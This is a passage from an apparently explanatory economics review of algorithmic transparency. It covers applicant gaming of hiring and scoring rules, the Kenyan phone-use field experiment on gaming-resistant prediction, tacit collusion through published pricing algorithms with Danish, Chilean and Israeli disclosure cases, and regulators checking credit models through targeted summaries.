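An employer could get these benefits by publishing only the causal feature and keeping the correlational one secret. Applicants would then know what to study without learning which feature to fake. If everyone already knew about the qualification, this partial disclosure would change nothing.

Applicants may also be wrong about how well the hidden feature predicts talent. If high-talent applicants in the example believed that the feature gave them a 90% chance of a job instead of 80%, they would refuse any qualification that cost more than 10. Wang finds that such overconfidence generally makes publication attractive to the employer in more situations, because secrecy discourages investment even more. The employer can still gain from publication if applicants underestimate how well the feature predicts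 talent.

### More than two features

A real hiring algorithm may use hundreds of features, many of them less useful than a qualification and harder to fake than glasses. Wang mentions the number of international conferences that an applicant to a doctoral programme has attended, and the pace or pitch of a candidate's voice in an interview. A published feature can keep some of its value when faking it takes real effort. In the example where the qualification costs more than 100 for everyone, publication would do no harm if faking the correlational feature also cost more than 100, because nobody would fake it. Wang shows that, after publication, the employer does at least as well when faking is costly as when it is free. A field experiment in Kenya has directly measured how much people will spend on gaming.

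Applicants can improve some features honestly or dishonestly. They can raise an exam score by studying or by cheating, and an employer that sees only the score can't tell which. Publishing the weight on the exam encourages both, so the benefit depends on which is easier. Interviews present a similar problem. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a paper on algorithmic evaluation in recruitment, argues that transparency may reduce candidates' stress but also encourage them to present themselves opportunistically.

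An employer may not know which features in its hiring algorithm cause better performance. Designers of machine-learning systems generally aim for accurate predictions, and a model can predict performance well using both features that make people productive and features that merely accompany talent. Before publishing the algorithm, the employer would need to find out which are which, for example by checking whether workers who gain a qualification after joining become more productive. If they do not, publication may lead applicants to spend money on a credential that does not improve their work.

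## A field experiment in Kenya on publishing a decision rule

The hiring model takes the cost of faking a feature as given. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured this cost by paying people in Nairobi according to how they used their phones. Their later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports that revealing an ordinary rule raised its prediction error by 23%. Revealing a rule designed to account for gaming raised the error by only 9.3% (about 8% in the 2020 version).

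### The app and the payments

Digital lenders in Kenya use phone records to score applicants, and around the time of the experiment an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that predicted a characteristic of each user, such as income, and paid the user according to the prediction.

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. An app recorded more than 1,000 measures of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week it offered every user a randomly chosen "challenge" and paid any earnings by mobile money.

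For the first 19 weeks, some users received a flat payment, while others earned money for a single behaviour. One challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers drew the rate for each behaviour at random from six values, two of them negative. They usually set the highest value so that a user at the 90th percentile of that behaviour would reach the maximum payment.

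In the final stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to users whose phone use resembled that of a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. Other offers were based on intelligence, marital status, technical skill or number of friends. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the correct payment was 1,000 shillings for people who had it and nothing for the rest. For income, the correct payment rose in proportion to earnings, up to 1,000 shillings at the 90th percentile. The actual payment depended on the app's prediction and was always between 50 and 1,000 shillings. Average weekly payments were close to the size of a typical digital loan, about $4.80, but did not have to be repaid.

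Users in the opaque group saw only the target and the maximum reward. Those in the transparent group also saw the full formula in words, with the amount added or subtracted for each behaviour, and could move sliders to see what they would earn. According to the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), no user was given a hidden rule for a target after seeing a revealed rule for it. Each rule used at most three behaviours, partly so that people could read it on a small screen.

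### What it costs to change a behaviour

Björkegren and colleagues use the flat-payment weeks to measure how each person normally uses their phone, and the random rewards to measure how much they will change that use for money. The researchers assume that the trouble of changing a behaviour by an amount d is equivalent to losing cd²/2, so each extra text is more trouble than the last. Someone paid β per text gains βd from sending d extra texts and does best at d = β/c. A big response to a small reward therefore means c is low.

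They estimated c for more than 60 behaviours. With money measured in cents, c was about 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of one cent would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls and one extra incoming call.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour to game the rule. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill accounted for little of this difference, since people who reported being skilled found gaming only 9% easier.

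The data broadly support the assumed cost formula, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. A reward for one behaviour can change another, but the researchers could not measure most of these side effects precisely, so they set those to zero.

### Training a rule to allow for gaming

Ordinary training finds the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead predict how people would respond to each possible set of weights, and choose the set with the smallest error once people have responded.

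Suppose a person's correct payment is x + y, where x measures their texting and y their calling. Each is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below average, and the two are unrelated. An ordinary rule gives both a weight of 1, and its payments are correct as long as nobody games it.

Now the app reveals the rule. Nobody can change their calls, but half the users can change their texts at a cost of c = 1/2, and the app cannot tell who they are. Each of these users adds 2 units of texting and receives 2 too much. The average squared error rises from 0 to 2, the same as if the app ignored behaviour and paid everyone the average.

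The app could subtract 1 from every payment to cancel the average overpayment, but it would then pay gamers 1 too much and everyone else 1 too little. It could also ignore texts, which would remove the gaming but lose useful information. Either change reduces the error only to 1.

A better rule lowers the weight on texts to about 0.6. Gamers add only 1.2 units, and each unit earns them less, so their payments rise by 0.72. The app subtracts the average rise across all users, 0.36, which leaves an error of 0.13 from gaming and 0.16 from giving texts too little weight.

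| Rule | Weight on texts | Amount subtracted | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, revealed | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary with lower payments, revealed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Texts ignored, revealed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaming-resistant, revealed | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

If people who text a lot also tended to call a lot, the best rule would give calls a weight above 1 to recover some of the information lost from texts. If people with higher correct payments found gaming easier, extra texts would indicate a higher correct payment, and the rule could give texts more weight.

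Many firms keep their rules secret and periodically retrain them on new data. In a simulation with three behaviours, Björkegren and colleagues found that retraining could fail badly. The ordinary rule's squared error was 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. After a thousand rounds of retraining, the error still swung between about 1,100 and 8,400, because each new rule was fitted as though people would keep behaving as they had under the last one. The gaming-resistant rule had an error of about 7, a modest improvement on the error of about 10 that the simulation's settings imply for a rule that ignores all three behaviours.

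### What happened when people saw the rule

The two rules for guessing income show the same adjustment on real data. The weights are in cents per call or text.

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it (c) | Ordinary weight | Gaming-resistant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
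| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The gaming-resistant rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and the weight on calls by only 13%.

The ordinary income rule rewarded people for making more calls and sending fewer texts. Those who could see the rule made about 14 more calls a week than usual and sent about 17 fewer texts, though these estimates are imprecise. Those who could not see it made fewer calls and sent more texts, apparently because they guessed wrongly about what it rewarded. Across all targets, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when people could see the rule, compared with 39% when they could not.

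The next table gives the typical gap between actual and correct payments for all targets combined, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| | Ordinary rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Revealed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When both rules were visible, the gaming-resistant rule's error was 11% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance.

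The 9.3% cost of transparency is the difference between the revealed gaming-resistant rule ($4.13) and the hidden ordinary one ($3.78). It therefore applies to an organisation that switches to the gaming-resistant rule when it publishes. For one that already uses a gaming-resistant rule, the increase is from $3.71 to $4.13, or about 11%. The 9.3% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 18%.

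An organisation may be able to estimate the cost of transparency before publishing a rule. Using only the costs measured in the first stage, the model predicted that transparency would have a cost of 9.8%. It was much less accurate for the ordinary rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when they were revealed, while the actual error was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, so it may not need precise cost estimates.

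They also tried a cheaper way to estimate costs, asking 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. Even so, according to the model, a rule based on the guesses would have removed most of the avoidable error for income, though it made no difference for intelligence.

### How far the result applies

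The 23% figure may be too high for a typical rule. Björkegren and colleagues chose targets partly because the ordinary and gaming-resistant rules for them differed, which tends to favour targets that are easy to game. They also revealed every weight and supplied a calculator. American rules on credit notices and European rules on rankings require far less, and the experiment did not test such partial disclosure.

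Secrecy also worked unusually well in the experiment because people had little time to work out a hidden rule, whereas real borrowers have longer. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Publishing a secret rule reduces accuracy less when people have already worked out part of it. But people who could see a rule in the experiment also had only a week to respond to it, and borrowers with more time and larger loans at stake might find easier ways to game it.

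One check casts more doubt on the estimated increase in error from transparency. Some participants in the final stage had earlier earned money for changing the same behaviours, which might have affected how they responded. Without those observations, the ordinary rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when revealed, so transparency does not appear to have increased it. The estimate for the hidden rule is very imprecise, and it is odd that removing 14% of the observations changed it so much. The gaming-resistant rule still did better than the ordinary one when both were visible, with an error of $4.11, so that finding is more secure than the estimated effect of transparency.

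For some targets, the rules also had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence. The ordinary rule for intelligence had an expected error of $4.97 without gaming, while paying everyone 500 shillings would have had an error of about $5.00. A digital lender with a longer record of each customer's phone use could probably predict better, so it might lose more accuracy by publishing its rule.

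Some evidence comes from public programmes, where the stakes are higher. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover of a Colombian welfare programme that let local officials see how it decided who was eligible. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In an Indonesian experiment, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. They could guess from the question what might count against them, without seeing a formula.

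### Accuracy is not consumer surplus

The experiment measures how far payments were from their targets and how readily people changed their behaviour. It does not measure consumer surplus, which can rise when payments become less accurate. Participants earned an average of $3.96 a week under the revealed ordinary rules and $3.54 under the gaming-resistant ones, so before counting their effort, they were better off with the less accurate rules. The research budget covered the overpayments, but a lender would have to recover such losses, perhaps by charging higher interest.

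The two-feature example shows who might lose money. Suppose the app keeps the weight of 1 on texts but subtracts 1 from every payment so that its average payment does not rise. A gamer gains 2 from the extra texts, spends 1 on sending them and loses the 1 that the app subtracts, so they are no better off. People who cannot game the rule lose 1. With the gaming-resistant rule, gamers still gain nothing on average, but the others lose only 0.36.

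Gaming can also harm people without making the app less accurate. If everyone gamed the rule by the same amount, the app could correct for it, but their effort would still be wasted.

This effort was probably small in the experiment. The estimated costs imply that someone of average gaming ability would spend effort worth about 2.7 cents a week on the revealed ordinary income rule and 0.6 cents on the gaming-resistant one, compared with average payments of more than $3. It may have been greater for other targets. Björkegren and colleagues leave out behaviour that is useful in itself, such as studying for an exam, so they do not measure the kind of improvement that publication can encourage in the hiring model.

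To estimate the effect on borrowers, a researcher would need to know how many good applicants a less accurate lender turns away, how much the loans would have been worth to them, and how much the lender raises its interest rates. They would also have to count the benefits of disclosure, such as the chance to correct a mistake in one's record. A lender could collect much of this information by publishing its rule in some towns and not others, then tracking approvals, interest rates and repayments. Showing the rule to randomly chosen applicants would work less well, because they could pass it on to others.

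## A pricing rule that competitors can read

A lender that publishes its scoring rule shows it to competing lenders as well as to borrowers. If a published rule sets prices, competitors can use it to predict how the firm will respond when they change their own prices. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, models two firms that can read each other's pricing algorithms and finds that their combined profits end up close to a monopolist's. This is called tacit collusion because the firms keep prices high by watching and responding to each other, without any agreement.

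The closest empirical evidence is about published prices rather than published algorithms, and it is mixed. After governments made sellers' prices public, concrete prices rose in Denmark and petrol stations' margins rose in Chile, but supermarkets in Israel cut their prices.

### How a matching rule removes the gain from a price cut

Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, can each charge a high or a low price. The table shows their daily profits, using figures from an example by Salcedo.

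| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 0, B earns 3 |
| A charges the low price | A earns 3, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

A and B each earn 1 more at the low price, whatever the other charges. If they set their prices only once, each therefore charges the low price and earns 1.

Now suppose A installs an algorithm that starts at the high price, checks B's price every hour and copies it. If B cuts its price, it earns 3 per day for an hour and 1 per day after that. Over the first 24 hours, it makes about 1.08 instead of 2. B could also cut its price for an hour and then raise it again, but A would still charge the low price during the next hour, when B would earn nothing. B would average 1.5 per day over those two hours, so it does best to leave its price high.

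If A's algorithm were secret, B would see only that A's price was high today. B could not tell whether A planned to undercut it tomorrow, which would cost B its whole profit. If B can read the algorithm, it doesn't have this worry, as long as A can't quickly replace the algorithm. Disclosure therefore lets A commit to its pricing rule, as it does for the seller in the purchase-history model, but here the commitment reassures a competitor.

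If the stations can choose any price, A's algorithm has to respond to a price cut with something worse for B than copying it. Otherwise B could cut its price by a penny, win every driver for an hour, and lose only a penny per litre once A followed. In one of Salcedo's examples, the algorithm charges the monopoly price until the rival charges anything else, and then drops its price to zero.

This stability leaves customers worse off. In the map example, two competing sellers would cut the price to zero and consumer surplus would be 1/2, compared with 1/8 at the monopoly price.

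### Why prices rise even from a low start

In most models of repeated competition, firms may collude, but charging low prices forever is also an equilibrium. Salcedo's result is stronger because, under certain conditions, every equilibrium leads to profits near the monopoly level. A two-day version with the same profits shows why.

A's algorithm charges the low price on day 1 and copies B's day 1 price on day 2. B reads the algorithm and has a chance to choose its response on day 1. A will get to replace its algorithm before day 2 with probability µ.

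If B charges the low price on day 1, it earns 1 that day. On day 2, it earns at most 1 if A has kept its algorithm and at most 3 if A has replaced it. B therefore expects to earn at most 2 + 2µ in total.

If B charges the high price on day 1, it earns nothing that day. But A will charge the high price on day 2 unless it replaces its algorithm, and B can then undercut it and earn 3. If A does replace the algorithm, B can still earn at least 1 by charging the low price. B therefore expects at least 3 − 2µ from charging the high price first, and this is the better option whenever µ is below 1/4. When µ is 0.1, for example, B expects at least 2.8 from charging the high price first and at most 2.2 from keeping its price low.

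A gains too, because it earns 3 on the day that B charges more. If A installs this algorithm, it can expect to earn more than the 2 it would get from two days of competition. B could do the same to A, so together they earn more than 4 in every equilibrium.

In the full model, customers arrive at random, and each firm can revise its algorithm only at random times. Once both firms have had a chance to revise, profits approach the monopoly level if customers arrive often and revisions are rare. A firm can install an algorithm that charges a high price as long as its rival does and zero otherwise. When the rival next revises its algorithm, it charges the high price too, because the alternative is a price war that lasts until the first firm's next revision.

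### Would a disclosure law create these conditions?

*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* calls the practical relevance of Salcedo's result controversial, because each firm has to be able to decode its rival's algorithm while that algorithm stays unchanged. A law that made firms publish their pricing code would make decoding much easier. But firms could still change the code, and if one did so every night, its rivals couldn't rely on the published version for long. A regulator that required notice before each change could unintentionally help firms collude, since rivals could then rely on a published algorithm for longer.

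Firms may not need a disclosure law to read a rival's pricing algorithm. According to *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), they can learn it quickly by trying different prices and watching how the rival responds. The paper criticises Salcedo for relying on a limit in which firms almost never revise their algorithms, but also concludes that some collusion is inevitable. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two short-sighted firms can reach collusive prices without learning each other's strategies.

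Secrecy therefore doesn't guarantee competition. Disclosure probably adds most to the danger where rivals can't work out an algorithm by watching prices, and personalised pricing is a likely example. A competitor can't easily see what a firm charges each customer, so it may not notice a discount, but it could calculate the discount if it had the firm's algorithm and similar customer data.

The danger also depends on what the algorithm responds to. If it uses only the firm's costs and its customers' data, publishing it does not threaten a rival that cuts prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reviews work by Brown and MacKay, who recommend banning algorithms that set prices according to competitors' prices. Such a ban would rule out A's matching algorithm whether or not B could read it, but it would also stop a firm from automatically cutting its price when a rival does.

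Rivals can respond to a published algorithm or copy it. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that each predict whether a customer will pay full price or needs a discount. Suppose each prediction is right 80% of the time. If the firms' mistakes are independent, a customer willing to pay full price has a 36% chance that at least one firm will offer a discount. If both firms use the same algorithm, the chance is only 20%. For a customer who won't pay full price, sharing an algorithm lowers the chance of finding a discount from 96% to 80%.

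When customers compare prices, the two firms can gain from making the same prediction errors, because neither will undercut the other. Jo and colleagues find that a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate algorithm because that algorithm's predictions are closer to its rival's. They do not model a disclosure law, but publication would make a rival's algorithm easier to imitate.

Competition law may not prohibit any of this. American courts generally treat tacit collusion as legal because the firms made no agreement, although Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the law can apply when algorithms are responsible. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a firm's public announcement of its pricing model as a possible invitation to collude. A disclosure mandate would weaken that evidence because the firm could say the law required the announcement.

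Current price notices reveal far less about a firm's pricing than its competitors know in these models. Neither New York's label nor the FTC's proposed notice would let a competitor predict how the firm would respond to a price cut.

### Two cases in which publication softened competition

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to publish list prices but give customers secret discounts, averaging more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish what customers actually paid for two grades of concrete at 18 plants in three regions. It hoped builders would shop around and force prices down.

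*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for these grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. Around Aarhus, Denmark, prices jumped by 20–25% between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. Prices at the four plants there had varied by up to 30% around their average, but that variation shrank to about 2–4%.

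Albaek and colleagues believe publication made it pointless to use secret discounts to take customers from a rival, because the rival would soon find out. Concrete sets quickly, so a plant can normally deliver only within about 20 miles, which leaves a typical customer with fewer than five plants to choose from. The producers could not easily have shared this information themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association, whereas the authority collected actual invoices.

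The study has no comparison group because the researchers could not get prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. Instead, they compare the reported prices with other prices and costs, and look for other possible causes of the increase. Construction was recovering in 1994, but the concrete industry had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, it had made over 50% more concrete while using only about 41% of its capacity. Cement, the main raw material, had become cheaper. Prices also rose much less in the other two regions, where publication should have mattered less. In Copenhagen, the authority covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, the plants were so far apart that they may hardly have competed anyway.

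The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996. It noted that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

Evidence from Chile allows a better comparison. From March 2012, petrol stations around Santiago had to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The rest of the country followed in stages by July. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) compared stations already on the website with those that had not yet joined, using data from six cities between 2010 and 2013.

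The website raised stations' margins by about 9%, or 6.5 pesos per litre. The margin is the pump price minus the wholesale price and taxes, so the percentage increase in the pump price was much smaller. Luco estimates that the average station gained about $27,000 in 2013. A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week could save between $8 and $38 a year by using the cheapest local station instead of picking one at random.

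Margins rose by about 12% in the poorest areas and fell by about 4% in the richest. Luco attributes the difference to how much drivers searched for prices, measured by use of a smartphone app near each station. Margins were highest where drivers searched a moderate amount and lower where they searched a lot.

The two-station example shows how both effects can occur. If B cuts its price, it gains 1 per day until A notices and loses 1 per day after that. If B looks 30 days ahead, the cut pays only if A takes more than 15 days to notice, so a website that alerts A within minutes removes the incentive to cut. But B also needs drivers to notice. If so few of them compare prices that the cut earns B only 1.5 per day instead of 3, the cut would not pay even if A never found out. A website that brings in more informed drivers therefore makes price cuts more profitable.

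The average effect in Chile is better established than this explanation. The estimated effect stays at about 9% in data that end in August 2012, although the stations joined in only four groups, which makes it harder to rule out chance. The app data do not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on rivals. Accounting for searches also leaves the estimated effect of income about the same size, though less precise, so income may matter for reasons other than search.

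### A case in which publication lowered prices

In May 2015, an Israeli law began requiring supermarket chains to post the price of every item in every store online and update it within an hour of a change. The chains had opposed the law, and the head of the largest warned that it could become a platform for coordinating prices.

Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, tracked the prices of 69 products in 61 stores belonging to five supermarket chains. They compared them with prices for the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already visible; for other products whose prices a consumer organisation already published; and for products at a drugstore chain exempt from the law. In all three comparisons, the supermarket prices fell by 4–5% more.

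The true fall may have been smaller, because a survey firm collected the earlier prices in stores, while the later ones came from a price-comparison website. When Ater and Rigbi instead compared supermarkets with small grocers, using official statistics collected the same way throughout, they found a fall of about 2%, though for only 12 products. Prices also fell less for popular products than for others, so shoppers probably saved less than the main estimate suggests.

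Few shoppers looked up the prices themselves. Two of the comparison websites together had about 38,000 monthly visitors, equal to about 2% of the number of Israeli households. But journalists used the data to compare the prices of hundreds of products, which had previously required visiting stores. Rami Levy, a discount chain, then quoted the results in its advertisements. Shoppers had reason to believe the advertisements because a newspaper or television programme had chosen which products to compare. Prices fell mostly at the more expensive chains, which is consistent with those chains losing an advantage over poorly informed shoppers.

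The chains also stopped charging different prices for the same product in different stores. Ater and Rigbi think the chains feared a public outcry, particularly because the media had criticised them for charging more in poorer areas. Food prices had helped set off mass protests in 2011, so Israeli chains may have been unusually worried about their reputations.

### What separates the cases

| | Danish concrete | Chilean petrol | Israeli supermarkets |
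|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Usually fewer than five plants within reach | Varied by area | Five chains had 63% of supermarket sales |
| What rivals could see before | List prices but not discounts | Pump prices, by visiting | Shelf prices, by visiting |
| Who seems to have used the data | Mainly producers | Stations, and drivers in some areas | Journalists and a discount chain |
| Effect | Prices up 15–20% | Margins up 9% | Prices down 4–5%, or 2% in official data |

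The number of sellers doesn't explain the difference by itself. Israel's supermarket industry was among the more concentrated in the developed world, yet prices fell. In Chile, the number of nearby rivals had no clear effect on how much margins rose. Having few sellers probably makes collusion possible but not certain.

Whether customers learn the prices seems to matter more. Luco cites a study by Federico Rossi and Pradeep Chintagunta of Italian motorways, where signs showing the prices at nearby stations reduced margins by 20%. Drivers saw the signs while deciding where to stop. In Israel, the information reached shoppers through the news and advertising. A website that customers rarely visit and nobody else publicises is more likely to help sellers.

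The Danish increase was the largest, and it came in the case where publication revealed prices that rivals could not otherwise observe. A supermarket could already send someone to read the prices on a competitor's shelves, although checking thousands of products in hundreds of stores would have been slow. The number of products may also explain why the Israeli chains did not manage to coordinate, since coordinating prices is much easier for two grades of concrete.

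However, giving rivals less information does not always restore competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies a petrol market in which competition weakened after an antitrust settlement cut off one firm's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. A firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond to them quickly, which in effect commits it to its own price. A disclosure law that covered only the largest firms could create a similar imbalance, because those firms would not see their smaller rivals' prices or algorithms.

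Collusion may also take time to develop. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to report the next day's prices to the authorities, and according to another study Luco cites, they took 12 years to learn to coordinate through the system. The Israeli data end in July 2016, 14 months after the law took effect, so they would not show any later increase.

By these criteria, a published pricing algorithm looks more like Danish concrete discounts than Israeli shelf prices. Rivals normally cannot see the algorithm unless it is published, and they have the expertise and incentive to read it. Most customers have neither the time nor the training, and a journalist looking for the cheapest shop needs shops' prices rather than their code. An algorithm could also help rivals more than past prices do, because they can see from it how the firm will respond to a price cut before they make one.

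A mandate could avoid much of this risk by requiring firms to tell customers only what they need to know: which personal data affect their price and whether each raises or lowers it. Competitors want to see how the algorithm responds to their prices, but customers have little use for that, so a firm could show it to a regulator alone.

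## A lender that must open its credit model to a regulator

A regulator that receives a lender's credit model in confidence still has to understand it. The model may combine hundreds of facts about each borrower in ways that nobody can fully describe, and the lender may not share the regulator's aims. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, find that banning complex models often reduces accuracy unnecessarily. They find that checking a short summary of the model works better, particularly if the summary covers the facts over which the lender and the regulator are likely to disagree.

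### The model

A lender wants to predict each applicant's chance of repaying as accurately as possible. The regulator also values accuracy but has another aim, such as smaller differences between the scores of majority and minority applicants, or more caution about loans that would fail in a recession.

The regulator sees only a summary of how the model's predictions change, on average, with a few chosen facts such as past defaults. The regulator may be unable to understand more detail, or the lender may have trade secrets to protect.

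The regulator can let the lender use any model. It can ban complex models and allow only a simple formula with a few facts, which the regulator can dictate because it understands the formula completely. Or it can allow any model whose summary matches values the regulator sets, so that the lender obeys the regulator on the facts in the summary but uses other facts as it likes.

### When a ban wastes accuracy

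This example adds numbers to one of the paper's illustrations. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, and a fifth have a home-equity credit line, which lets them borrow against their house. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. The lender, averaging over good and bad times, thinks a credit line raises that chance by 5 points. The regulator worries about a recession, in which a credit line would lower it by 10 points.

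The table shows the average squared difference, in points, between the lender's predictions and those the regulator would make, assuming the two sides agree on the average prediction.

| What the regulator does | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| Leaves the lender free | 36 |
| Allows a model that uses only past default | 16 |
| Allows a model that uses only the credit line | 100 |
| Allows both facts and checks the effect of past default | 36 |
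| Allows both facts and checks the effect of the credit line | 0 |

Here, a ban on everything except past default is better for the regulator than leaving the lender free. The lender and the regulator disagree by 15 points about how a credit line affects the chance of repayment, so the regulator would rather have the lender ignore credit lines. If the lender instead thought that a credit line lowered the chance of repayment by 4 points, the disagreement would be only 6 points. The figure for a free lender would drop to about 6, while the figure for the ban would stay at 16. Leaving the lender free would then be better for the regulator, because the lender would still be too generous to people with credit lines, but less so than a model that ignored them.

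Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this. A complex model with a summary is better for the regulator when the part of the disagreement that the summary leaves out is smaller than the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula can't capture. Banning complex models therefore makes sense only if the conflict is large and hard to detect, or if simple models predict almost as well.

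Banning an input can even create a conflict between the company that builds a program and the customers who use it. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that predicts a disease from blood pressure and heart conditions. The company tunes it to patients in general, while each hospital cares about its own. If the program can use both facts, the best prediction for a given patient is the same in every hospital, so the company and the hospitals agree. If a rule removes heart conditions, the program has to use blood pressure as a proxy for them. The right weight on blood pressure then depends on how often high blood pressure and heart conditions occur together, which varies between hospitals. This assumes the company has enough data on every type of patient.

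### Why the summary should focus on the conflict

In the credit-line example, past default accounts for 96% of the variation in a free lender's predictions. A summary that describes the model as fully as possible would therefore show past default, as would many standard explanation tools. The regulator would learn a lot about the model but could not correct the one thing it objects to. A summary of the credit line would describe only 4% of the variation, but it would let the regulator remove the whole disagreement.

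By the same logic, a regulator that wants to reduce racial differences should look at the facts that best predict an applicant's race, even if other facts better predict repayment. For this to work, the regulator needs to know each applicant's race, or at least have a good estimate of it, but the lender does not.

### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on the credit records of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They built each model on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. The complex models used 518 variables and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The simple models used a linear formula with five variables, and the summaries also covered five.

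The researchers inferred from names and addresses that about a fifth of the people belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. In the table, the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. The last column, calculated from the paper's error figures, shows how much of the variation in repayment each model explains. The figures come from the paper's July 2023 version, and the abstract of the May 2024 revision gives the same conclusions.

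| Policy | Majority approval rate minus minority rate | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lender free | 4.5 points | 28% |
| Simple model, chosen by the lender | 1.8 points | 15% |
| Simple model, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 points | 12% |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 points | 21% |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.0 points | 21% |

The general summary mostly covered past trouble with debt, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted summary included average credit limits and whether people paid their cards in full, which are more closely related to access to credit. In the free lender's model, a higher credit limit and paying in full both lowered the predicted risk of default. Under the regulator's target, the effect of paying in full shrank by about four-fifths, and a higher credit limit slightly raised the predicted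 risk.

The ban did more for minority applicants than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, the simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 points, but in the results the gap falls from 4.5 points to 1.0. The average difference in scores, which is what the regulator in the paper's model cares about, was also slightly smaller under the simple model (3.5 points) than under the targeted summary (4.0 points). The ban's main drawback was lower accuracy.

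Most of that loss came from the limit of five variables. A linear formula with all 518 variables explained 26% of the variation, almost as much as the boosted trees, which fits Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple methods do well on structured data. A regulator willing to read a formula with 518 weights could therefore ban boosted trees with little loss of accuracy, though it might not understand the formula much better than the trees. A commercial credit score on its own explained 21%, as much as the complex model with a targeted summary. Blattner and colleagues also tried limits of ten and twenty variables, and complex models with a summary still outperformed simple ones.

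In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession, while the lender gave a recession a weight of 20%. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The choice of summary hardly mattered because both kinds used similar facts. Either summary reduced the average squared error in a recession from 0.178 to about 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model.

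Blattner and colleagues conclude that both the lender and the regulator prefer a complex model with a summary to a ban on complex models. In the recession test, this seems to depend on who chooses the simple model. Measured with the lender's own weights, the lender's error is 0.131 under the targeted summary, 0.142 with a simple model dictated by the regulator, and 0.123 with a simple model the lender picks. A lender might therefore welcome a ban that let it choose the simple model.

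The tests give some idea of who would lose from a ban, though they do not measure consumer surplus because they leave out interest rates and what a loan is worth to the borrower. In normal times, the lender's simple model approved 88% of the people who would repay, compared with 90% for its complex model, and 63% of those who would default, compared with 53%. So a ban would deny loans to some good borrowers and give more people debts they could not repay.

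The regulator in these tests also needs the lender's data and technical skill similar to the lender's, because it has to work out its own ideal model to set the right values for the summary. The lender in the tests wants only accuracy. A lender that wanted to discriminate could try to do so through facts outside the summary, and the tests do not show how well a five-variable check would catch it.

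A regulator also has to decide when to examine the model. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) divide the process into the periods before the firm trains an algorithm, after training but before use, and after use begins. They see a particular opportunity in rules that apply to the trained algorithm before use. A regulator can test a finished credit model on thousands of past applications before it affects anyone, which it could hardly do with a loan officer.

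### When a firm says it needs secrecy

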